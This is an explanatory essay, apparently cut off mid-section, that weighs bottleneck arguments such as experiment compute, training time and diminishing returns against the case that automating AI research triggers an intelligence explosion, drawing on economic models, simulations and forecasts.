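# Bottleneck arguments for expecting automated AI research to stay gradual

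## How AI research produces faster AI progress

AI research and development is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. People at AI companies propose changes to how models learn, test them on computers, and build the ones that work into the next model. AI systems now do a growing share of this work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, the share AI did with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. An automated researcher is an AI system that does some or all of the work of a human AI researcher.

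People disagree about how much automating AI research will speed up AI progress. Some expect gradual change, in which progress becomes at most a few times faster and the speedup does not compound. Others expect each new system to speed up the development of the next until years of progress happen in months. This matters for safety because a developer that tests its models for dangerous abilities at intervals is assuming that capabilities will not jump far between tests.

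### What makes a model more capable

Both camps use much the same model of AI progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) presents it in its simplest form. An AI system's capabilities depend on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it, and on algorithmic efficiency, which is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Efficiency rises as methods improve. By one measure, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

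Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer with four times the chips and methods three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. That is roughly a year's growth, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, though the figures for models since 2024 are uncertain. Multiplying the two is a simplification, since some methods help only in very large models.

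Researchers improve algorithmic efficiency by having ideas and testing them. The tests use experiment compute, the computing power used to try out research ideas rather than to do final training runs or serve users. Automated researchers also need computing power to run, called inference compute. Better methods produce a more capable model, which in turn helps find better methods, creating a feedback loop.

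### One idea, from proposal to release

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model wastes computation because its training text, scraped from the web, repeats the same passages many times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists removing such duplicates among the easy gains that AI research has already used up.

The idea first needs people, or automated researchers in their place, to notice the problem, judge it worth testing and write the code that finds the duplicates. Testing the idea then requires chips. A small test might train two small models with the same amount of computation, one on the raw text and one on the cleaned text, and compare them.

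A test at this size can make a poor idea look good or miss a valuable one. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, brings large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute. The team therefore repeats the comparison on larger models, using more chips and waiting longer each time, and someone decides after each result whether the next test is worth running. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, the research organisation Forethought interviewed AI researchers, who expected experiments to hold progress back even with abundant AI labour, partly because the runs themselves take time.

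If the idea survives, the developer includes it in the recipe for the next large model. The training run needs many chips and a lot of data, and Chan and colleagues say current runs take up to three months or more. The developer then refines the model in a shorter stage called post-training, checks it, and often uses it internally before releasing it. The idea begins to speed up the search for other ideas once the company is using the new model. Some improvements avoid most of the wait because, as Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, post-training changes take much less time than training a new model.

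### Faster researchers and faster progress

A labour speedup is how many times faster researchers do their own work because of AI. A progress speedup is how many times faster AI capabilities improve as a result, and it is usually much smaller. AI companies often report labour speedups. In *When AI builds itself*, for example, Anthropic reported that its engineers were each contributing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Even a real eightfold gain in coding would not increase the supply of chips or make training runs finish sooner.

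Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much the two speedups may differ. She works backwards from a doubling in the pace of overall progress, which the nonprofit evaluator METR reported at Anthropic in November 2026.

Suppose that chips and better methods used to contribute equally to the growth of effective compute, one unit each per year. To double the total to four units while chips still contribute one, methods must contribute three. Cotra estimates that methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speedup are uncertain. She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally in finding better methods. If experiment compute stays the same, the labour speedup must be the square of the speedup in methods, so between 4 and 9. Faster research also uses up the easy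 ideas sooner, so the labour speedup must keep growing to hold the new pace. By her estimate, it must reach about 10 after some months.

Cotra defines a tenfold labour speedup as each researcher living through ten working days for every day that passes outside. Ten times the staff would achieve less, because people get in each other's way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, gives a similar figure, a labour speedup of around 8 times for a doubling of progress, taken from a forecasting model by another group, the AI Futures Project. Both figures come from models rather than measurements.

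The speedup from automating research depends largely on how easily labour can substitute for compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Cotra's square rule assumes a σ of 1, at which adding labour always helps, but with diminishing returns. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits how much output can grow. For example, with a σ of 0.5 and equal weights on the two inputs, unlimited labour could at most double research output if experiment compute stayed fixed. No number of automated researchers could then produce the threefold gain in the example above.

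Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition than either speedup, because it requires progress to keep getting faster with no growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. A company could double its pace of progress without meeting this condition if the pace then held steady or fell.

### The Jones equation

To tell a lasting acceleration from a temporary one, researchers borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how technology grows. Applied to AI, it reads:

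Ȧ = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and Ȧ is its rate of improvement. R is research effort, and δ is a constant for how productive that effort is. The rate of improvement is proportional to research effort raised to one power, times current efficiency raised to another.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) attributes the exponents to two effects. λ (lambda) reflects "stepping on toes", which means that researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the effort only doubles the rate of improvement. β (beta) reflects "fishing out", which means that later ideas tend to be harder to find than earlier ones.

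Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, δ × R^λ / A^β. With β equal to 1 and a fixed research effort, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate. Steady growth therefore requires research effort to keep growing, and for most of AI's history companies increased it by hiring people and buying chips. When growth is steady, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort equals λ/β, the returns to research. If effort and efficiency both triple every year, this ratio is 1.

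The equation also shows why a one-time boost to research speeds up growth only temporarily. Suppose AI makes every researcher ten times as fast, once, and the company then goes on hiring and buying chips at its old rate. Growth jumps at first, but the faster research uses up ideas more quickly, so growth drifts back towards its old rate. The company remains ahead of where it would have been, but its lead stops widening.

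Ord considers the case in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and A measures how efficiently the automated researchers run. Doubling A doubles the number of researchers the chips can support. Because research effort rises in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if the returns to research exceed 1.

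The table gives an invented example of each regime. Each row covers five doublings of efficiency, a 32-fold gain. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent pace that Chan and colleagues use in their calculation.

| Regime | λ | β | Returns to research (λ/β) | Months for each successive doubling | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzling out | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 4.5, 5.9, 7.8, 10.3, 13.6 | 42 |
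| Steady growth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 22.5 |
| Acceleration | 1 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5 | 14 |

"Fizzling out" is a slightly misleading name, because efficiency still rises 32-fold in three and a half years and keeps rising afterwards, though ever more slowly. Growth stays steady only if the two exponents match exactly. Chan and colleagues work through a case close to the bottom row, in which each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before and the pace of progress rises tenfold within about 17 months. Some published estimates of the returns to research are above 1, and others are below it.

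Taken literally, the bottom row implies that efficiency becomes infinite in less than 19 months, because the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into that period. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects this. Physical limits would get in the way, and so would the time needed for each loop from better AI to better research and back. Ord shows that if that time cannot fall below some minimum, growth can still outrun any exponential but cannot become infinite by a fixed date.

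### Why full automation need not run away

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues argue that it might not. In the top row of the table, AI does all the research and the automated workforce grows 32-fold, but progress still slows because each discovery requires a larger increase in research effort than the previous one provided.

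Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* distinguishes an initial jump in progress from what follows it. Progress jumps when automated researchers first become able to do the whole job, because a company can run vastly more of them than it has human researchers. How the pace changes after that depends on the returns to research. If they are below 1, the new pace may be very high and still decline from then on. Good's argument establishes that the feedback loop exists, but not how strong it is.

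In Tadepalli's model, progress can accelerate even though AI never takes over all of the research tasks. For this to happen, the share of tasks that only humans can do must shrink quickly enough, and automated researchers must become cheaper to run quickly enough. Faster change in one cannot make up for change that is too slow in the other. The model deliberately covers only the compute that runs automated researchers, so it can't be used to determine whether a shortage of chips for experiments or training would stop the process.

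A bottleneck is an input to research that limits total progress however much the other inputs grow. The case for gradual progress rests on four constraints, the last of which is a bottleneck only in a looser sense. First, experiment compute may run short, because ideas need chips to test them and automated researchers can produce ideas faster than anyone can build chips. Second, training time may set the pace, because a run of several months delays the next generation of automated researchers however good the present one is. Third, data and human judgement may hold research back where AI cannot quickly check its own answers or lacks the taste to choose worthwhile problems. Fourth, each discovery may take so much more effort than the last that even a fast-growing automated workforce cannot keep up. This rising difficulty is the only one of the four constraints that the simple Jones equation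 includes.

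## The case that automated research will speed progress up only moderately

The four constraints all support the argument that automated researchers multiply only one input to research, labour, so the other inputs limit how fast research can go. Most people who hold this view accept that AI already does much of the work at AI companies and will do more, but they doubt that progress will speed up nearly as much as the work does.

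### One input multiplied, the others fixed

Computer engineers have a formula for this situation, Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup of a whole process when only part of it gets faster:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that was sped up, and s is how many times faster that part has become. Suppose, for example, that one round of research takes ten weeks. Researchers work for six of those weeks and wait for experiments to run for the other four.

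| Labour speedup | Weeks of work | Weeks of waiting | Total weeks | Speedup of the whole round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 4 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |

Going from a fourfold to a tenfold labour speedup saves less than a week. If work and waiting each took half the time, unlimited labour could at most double the pace. The earlier example with σ = 0.5 has the same limit because the two formulas are identical.

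As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review of that code became the new bottleneck. But the company has begun to automate review too, with Claude checking proposed changes before they go in. Anthropic found that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

Automation can't supply a company with more chips so easily, but it may help the company get more out of the chips it has. Amdahl's law treats the four weeks of waiting as fixed, but a team with plentiful labour might shorten them by writing faster code, testing on smaller models or stopping unpromising runs early. The maximum speedup depends on how far such savings can go, and published estimates of σ vary.

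### Why more automated researchers may add less and less

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert made the case for gradual progress in *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026). He expects AI models to become central to building their successors, but with much of the benefit lost in the process. He argues that a runaway loop of self-improvement has to run without people, produce a bigger gain each cycle, and keep its efficiency. He thinks friction will undermine all three conditions, and that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

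Lambert still expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years. Progress can also be linear on a scale of capabilities while effective compute grows exponentially, if each equal step up the scale takes several times as much compute as the last.

One source of friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error in predicting text. But a model with a lower error is not always more useful, and developers must improve many abilities at once without damaging others. Lambert estimates that the last 1–3% of performance accounts for over 90% of the difficulty of post-training. He also remembers the excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, about AutoML, methods for automatically finding better model designs, which never changed his job.

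Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that developers have recently made models better at coding and mathematics by training them on problems whose answers a computer can check. Salvaggio argues that better results on such problems do not show that a model has gained the other skills it would need to improve itself.

Adding more agents also has limits. Copies of one model tend to suggest similar solutions, and someone has to find useful work for them all. Lambert says a researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, but few people gain even more from 30 or 40. Hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day, and he expects AI models to have the same difficulty when they direct agents. The remaining limits would then be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take.

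The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam reviews experiments with groups of agents in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026). He concludes that extra agents help to solve many problems faster but do much less to help a model solve harder ones, though he admits that there is less experimental data than he would like. The economics writer Noah Smith, introducing the essay on his blog, mentions a possible counterexample, OpenAI's solution of the famous Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, which many people credit to a large group of agents.

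The last source of friction Lambert describes is organisational. People decide which projects get chips, and he doubts that any company will let AI systems experiment on their own with billions of dollars' worth of computing power. He thinks this will slow improvement only slightly.

These frictions reflect an older idea, the "complexity brake", which Lambert takes from the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Allen argued that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. The evidence Lambert quotes is that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak support for a claim about AI, since patent numbers also depend on the law and on what companies choose to patent. The fishing-out effect in the Jones equation expresses much the same idea in a form researchers can test against data from AI.

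Lambert and Anthropic disagree most clearly about where progress comes from. Lambert thinks AI will be very good at improving existing methods but may not produce the new approaches needed for new kinds of AI. Anthropic replies that such breakthroughs, like the transformer, are years apart even now. In between, researchers make models bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and the company says Claude already excels at this. If Anthropic is right, AI could speed up most progress without making such a breakthrough. Lambert's limit would still apply if current methods stopped yielding improvements before anyone found new ones.

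### How strong the feedback loop is

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam estimated that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, even with AI doing all of the research. He calls for better data and warns that he may be one more forecaster who underestimated AI.

Some of his evidence comes from OpenAI, where AI use per researcher, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), rose 124-fold. Experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold, so each doubling of AI use went with about 7% more experiments on average. A shortage of experiment compute would produce this pattern. But the count doesn't show whether researchers chose better experiments or learned more from each one, and much of the extra AI use may have gone to work other than experiments.

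Naam also argued in September that progress showed no sign of accelerating. Two months later, METR reported that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises more recent sceptical work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has accelerated but find that each further unit of it requires more research spending. They conclude that an intelligence explosion is less likely because ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

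### A small speedup and one that fades

People who hold the gradual view expect a speedup that is small and does not compound, but either claim can be true without the other. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes people who agree that progress would speed up but expect something to block the explosive feedback loop.

Suppose AI makes progress 1.3 times as fast at one company in the first year, and this multiple grows by 30% a year. At a second company, AI makes progress five times as fast immediately, but the multiple shrinks by a fifth each year. A safety plan could fail at either company. The first company's speedup looks harmless initially but exceeds tenfold by the ninth year. The second company's speedup never compounds, but after six years the company has made over 18 years of progress at the old pace, compared with about 17 at the first.

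Naam's estimate is about compounding, while Lambert doubts that the speedup will be large or that it will compound. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a more exact reason why progress might not compound. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he objects to the assumption in standard models, including the Jones equation, that progress could be made as fast as anyone liked by adding enough researchers.

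Trammell finds this implausible. He imagines a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but each experiment still has steps that must wait for earlier ones.

He therefore adds another input, parallelization technology, which means the tools and methods for dividing research up, doing the parts at the same time and combining the results. Useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort these tools can coordinate. If a company had a million automated researchers but could coordinate only 50,000 of them, a second million would add nothing.

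After full automation, growth depends on how fast the tools improve. If they improve as fast as research effort grows, the standard result holds, and growth explodes whenever the returns to research are high enough. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, though later. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate, possibly to several times today's for years, without making it climb indefinitely.

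Trammell thinks automated research will probably still lead to an explosion. He expects a large one-time gain from replacing people with AI, because copies of a model can share code and experiment records without years of training. But the copies also share their biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to work out quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

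Researchers have barely studied how fast parallelization technology improves. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time and seeing at what group size extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

### What AI developers expect

Anthropic accepts much of the bottleneck argument but does not expect gradual progress. Its June 2026 paper *When AI builds itself* describes three possible futures.

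In one scenario, the trend in AI capabilities stalls. More compute and data might not produce the judgement of a great researcher, or chips and electricity might run short. Anthropic says it doesn't think this is likely, because every capability it can measure has followed the same curve so far.

In another scenario, AI does most of the development while people choose the research directions and judge the results. Anthropic thinks "we're likely heading into this scenario". It applies Amdahl's law to this scenario, and says its staff already have far more ideas than the company can pursue. But it expects efficiency gains to keep compounding, until organisations of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Those figures describe the output of organisations in general, so they can't be converted into a speedup of AI progress.

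In the last scenario, AI systems build their own successors, and the pace of progress depends entirely on how much compute they have and how quickly they learn to use it more efficiently. Limited compute would not necessarily make progress slow, because better methods get more from the same chips.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who co-wrote the piece, has since made a stronger claim. In *Import AI 477*, he introduced an October speech to economists and bankers by writing that "we're in the early stages of the singularity" (Clark, 2026).

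OpenAI's public statements do not support the gradual view either. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the world had reached the "larval version of recursive self-improvement", as quoted in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. In *The window for action may close*, Stan (2026) reported in September that scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic had joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in warning that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion.

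These companies see evidence that outsiders do not, but their alarm may also have other sources. In September, Lambert (2026) suggested in *Where I stand on RSI* that the competitive culture of the leading companies amplifies any concern about AI. He thought this explained more of the recent alarm than secret breakthroughs did, though he stressed his uncertainty. He wrote that a fundamental breakthrough that took imagination would change his mind.

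Data from inside OpenAI and Google give the sceptics some support. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI completes in practice, measured by how long they would take a person, with forecasts based on benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the forecast lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This is good evidence that benchmarks overstate what AI can do on messy research work, but it does not establish how much AI speeds up progress by doing very large numbers of the shorter tasks.

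### What forecasters expected

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a small survey of eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting world events. The respondents forecast whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration.

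The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. On the assumption that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. The experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, however, if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

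A threefold acceleration of effective compute is a demanding test. If chips and better methods had contributed equally and chips kept growing at the old rate, methods would have to improve five times as fast as before, which by Cotra's square rule takes a 25-fold labour speedup. The two-year period would also have to start by the beginning of 2027. If 2027 kept to the old pace, 2028 alone would have to bring five years' worth of progress at that pace. Some of the doubt may therefore have been about timing rather than whether such a speedup is possible. METR calls the results only suggestive because the panel was small and its members disagreed widely.

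More recent forecasts also differ mainly in degree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports a November discussion between Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Erdil saw about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo saw a chance of more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both said that even the lower probability justifies serious planning.

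The host, Dwarkesh Patel, had recently moved towards Kokotajlo's side. Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away, but he now expects it by 2030.

Lambert used an AI-written summary of another of Patel's interviews to collect predictions of when AI will make AI researchers ten times as productive. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said about two years. The researcher Charlie O'Neill said five to ten, because researchers must still absorb information and decide which experiment to run next. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress will eventually require a roughly tenfold labour speedup, so progress could speed up only moderately even if Schulman is right.

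*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed progress up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was about 2, with a range from roughly 1.3 to 3, so Greenblatt's highest figure is about the same as METR's lowest. A doubling is still gradual if it goes no further, but it came sooner than he expected.

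## The case that automated research could run away without more chips

The opposing view goes back to I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first machine to outdo people at every intellectual task would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He assumed that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis and suggests that critics have the best chance of success if they attack it.

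Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence lets a machine build a successor that is only 5% better than itself, which then builds one 2.5% better, and so on. The improvements never stop, but they total only about 21%, including the first 10%. The thesis would also fail if intelligence had an upper limit, or if smarter machines were not better at designing machines.

Chalmers also shows that the argument works for any ability, as long as having more of it makes a system better at creating systems with that ability. It does not need a single quantity called intelligence. The modern version uses the ability to do AI research.

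### Better software as a source of researchers

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out this version of the case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They ask what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same. Any acceleration would then have to come from software, which here means everything other than hardware that improves AI, including algorithms, data and post-training.

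Automated research could start with a very large workforce, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, and the same chips can run many copies once training ends. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips used to train a leading model could probably already run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that this would rise to many millions within a few years. The first automated researchers might think very slowly, however. If each needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect better software to shorten this time soon afterwards, and roughly guess that AI efficiency would then double every one or two months instead of about every six.

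In their toy example, one automated researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can run two researchers. Progress fizzles out if each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, but explodes if it takes only 1.5 times as many.

| Doubling | Researchers at work | Papers needed (fizzle) | Months (fizzle) | Papers needed (explosion) | Months (explosion) |
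|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Although ideas get harder to find, progress accelerates if the workforce doubles with each advance and the number of papers needed for the next one less than doubles. This is equivalent to returns to research being above 1. Eth and Davidson estimated from past data that returns were probably above 1, but they lowered their estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips.

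In the model, efficiency doubles ten times, a thousandfold gain, in about seven and a half months. It becomes infinite after eight months, but Ord points out that such a model can be wrong about the end of the process and still describe a very large range of capabilities correctly.

Even progress that eventually fizzles could be fast at first. If the first doubling takes a month and returns are 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think this may be similar to the yearly growth in AI capacity they saw in 2025 from chips and software combined. This growth would come when AI could already do all AI research.

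Returns must eventually fall to zero, since no software can get unlimited performance out of a fixed set of chips. Eth and Davidson see no good reason for this limit to lie just above human ability. Humans were the first species on Earth able to do science, and are presumably not the most intelligent possible.

### Simulating what happens after full automation

Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate the size of the explosion in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. Experiment compute stays fixed, and the result depends on four uncertain inputs.

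| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Benefit of parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speedup is far below 900 because the extra researchers share the same chips and get in one another's way. In the formula Davidson and Houlden use, thinking 30 times as fast makes software progress 5.5 times as fast, while having 30 times as many researchers makes it 2.8 times as fast. The combined speedup is a factor of 15. They also drew on a survey of five AI researchers, whose direct answers implied a factor of about 10. They chose a lower median of 8 to be cautious, since earlier AI systems may already have used up some of the easy gains.

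After the initial jump, each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where r is the returns to research. The last input, p, is how many times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of parallel labour doubles. Davidson and Houlden assume that software, measured by how much useful research labour it provides, used to double every three months, so with an eightfold speedup the first doubling takes about 11 days. At the median values, the next one takes about 3% less time.

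That acceleration does not last, because the simulation lowers r by a fixed amount with every doubling until r reaches zero at the limits of software. Starting from 1.2, r drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach those limits, and progress slows from then on.

The distance itself is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 calculations, compared with 10^24 for a person's lifetime of learning. Matching human learning efficiency would therefore be an improvement of about four factors of ten, or between two and six given the uncertainty. They add another four to ten for better data and for learning methods that a biological brain cannot use. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they count each factor of ten as a year of progress. For comparison, the compute needed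 to match GPT-2 has fallen by just under three factors of ten since 2019.

To combine the uncertainties, a computer picks a random value for each input, runs the simulation, and repeats this many times. The estimated probability of a result is the share of runs that produce it. The computer draws the distance to the limits uniformly from its range. It draws every other input uniformly on a log scale, so an initial speedup between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32.

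| Progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the one-year figures to 60% and 20%. They define a year's worth of progress as a year of total AI progress at the 2020 to 2024 pace, and they attribute half of that progress to software and half to compute. Without more compute, fitting three years' worth into one year therefore requires software to improve six times as fast as it did in that period. Three years is about the time between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. They do not expect 30 years of progress in one year without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

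### What the probabilities depend on

The one-year results depend heavily on the initial speedup in software progress. With the range Davidson and Houlden chose, software initially improves at least 6 times as fast in about 60% of runs. If that pace stayed constant for a year, all those runs would produce at least three years of progress. Ten years of progress would require software to improve 20 times as fast, and about 17% of runs start at or above that speed. Both percentages are very close to the results of the full simulation, so over a year the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out.

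The feedback loop matters much more for the extreme results. Ten years of progress in four months requires software to improve 60 times as fast on average. No run starts above 32 times, so all of the 12% that reach this result must accelerate. A sceptic who rejects the feedback loop entirely would therefore still have to explain why the first jump would be small.

The jump depends on how well labour can replace experiment compute. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, the same value Cotra uses. The earlier example with a σ of 0.5, in which research output can at most double, would put the initial speedup at the bottom of their range. The evidence on σ is mixed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that labour replaces compute easily in one version of its model but poorly in another, which assumes that the experiments that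 matter are near the scale of the largest models.

The simulation includes several of the obstacles that sceptics raise: the number of chips stays fixed, parallel researchers partly duplicate one another's work, and ideas become harder to find as software approaches its limits. The results barely change in a second version that also includes the time needed to train each new generation of models and uses some of the efficiency gains to shorten training runs.

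A third version replaces the sudden jump with a five-year build-up. The chance of three years of progress in one year is 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. Davidson and Houlden think the rise is because they gave this version higher returns and more distant limits, to allow for its earlier starting point.

Davidson and Houlden leave out other obstacles by assuming that AI can do every research task from the first day and that the company never pauses for safety checks, legal review or to let people understand what is happening. According to Tadepalli, before full automation, the tasks that still need people would eventually limit efficiency gains, and automating more tasks without those gains would spread the same computing power more thinly. Davidson and Houlden also assume that each doubling of effective compute will add as much capability as it has in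 the past. They admit that this may be optimistic, because developers might have to use a lot of computing power to produce good data.

Some of their assumptions make the estimate too low. AI companies would almost certainly keep buying chips, for example.

### Slowing an explosion without preventing it

In a talk at Anthropic in 2023, Davidson went through the main objections and concluded that "no bottleneck is decisive". He thought long training runs would slow progress a lot, but that a company making rapid gains could trade some of those gains for shorter runs. He considered the need for large experiments the strongest objection, though he expected abundant AI labour to find ways to learn more from less compute. He hoped that people's insistence on approving important decisions would remain a bottleneck.

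A possible way around each bottleneck shows that an explosion could happen, but not that it is likely, because several workarounds might have to succeed together. If automated researchers had an 80% chance of overcoming each of four independent obstacles, they would have only a 41% chance of overcoming all four. The true chance could be higher because the real obstacles are not independent. More efficient training, for instance, shortens training runs and also reduces the compute that experiments need.

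Chan and colleagues offer a more direct reason to expect a large speedup. AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower, so they suggest that far more and faster researchers could have a large effect in the other direction. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because ten times less labour and ten times more labour change the pace by the same factor only if σ is 1. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, ten times less labour would make research 5.5 times slower, but ten times more would make it only 1.8 times faster.

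In the same paper, Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far slow processes such as training runs could hold back AI progress, and no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate. They still conclude that the existing evidence is consistent with an explosion.

Supporters of this view have also become less extreme over time. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that few people now think an explosion could happen overnight, because experiments and training runs take time. It describes one camp that expects an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, driven by better algorithms, and another that expects 5 to 20 years of gradually accelerating change, driven mainly by AI systems helping to produce more chips and robots. The second camp can accept most of the bottleneck argument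 about software and still expect the world to change very quickly.

Forethought researchers Eth and Davidson think a software explosion is "at least decently likely" if AI automates all of AI research and people do not intervene, but they say nobody can be confident either way. In his talk, Davidson said he knew of few careful measurements of what happens when a scientific field suddenly gets vastly more labour while its other inputs stay the same.

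Davidson and Houlden call their simulation a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. Many of the inputs are guesses, and the simulation leaves out the possibility that current methods stop yielding improvements soon after full automation. Even with that possibility left out, their figures imply about a 40% chance that software alone never produces three years of progress in one year.

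## Whether faster researchers run out of computing power for experiments

Cotra's square rule and Davidson and Houlden's simulation both set σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute, to 1. The strongest bottleneck argument is that σ is actually well below 1, so a shortage of chips for experiments would keep the speedup small.

### How labour and compute combine

Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with a constant-elasticity production function. For AI research it reads:

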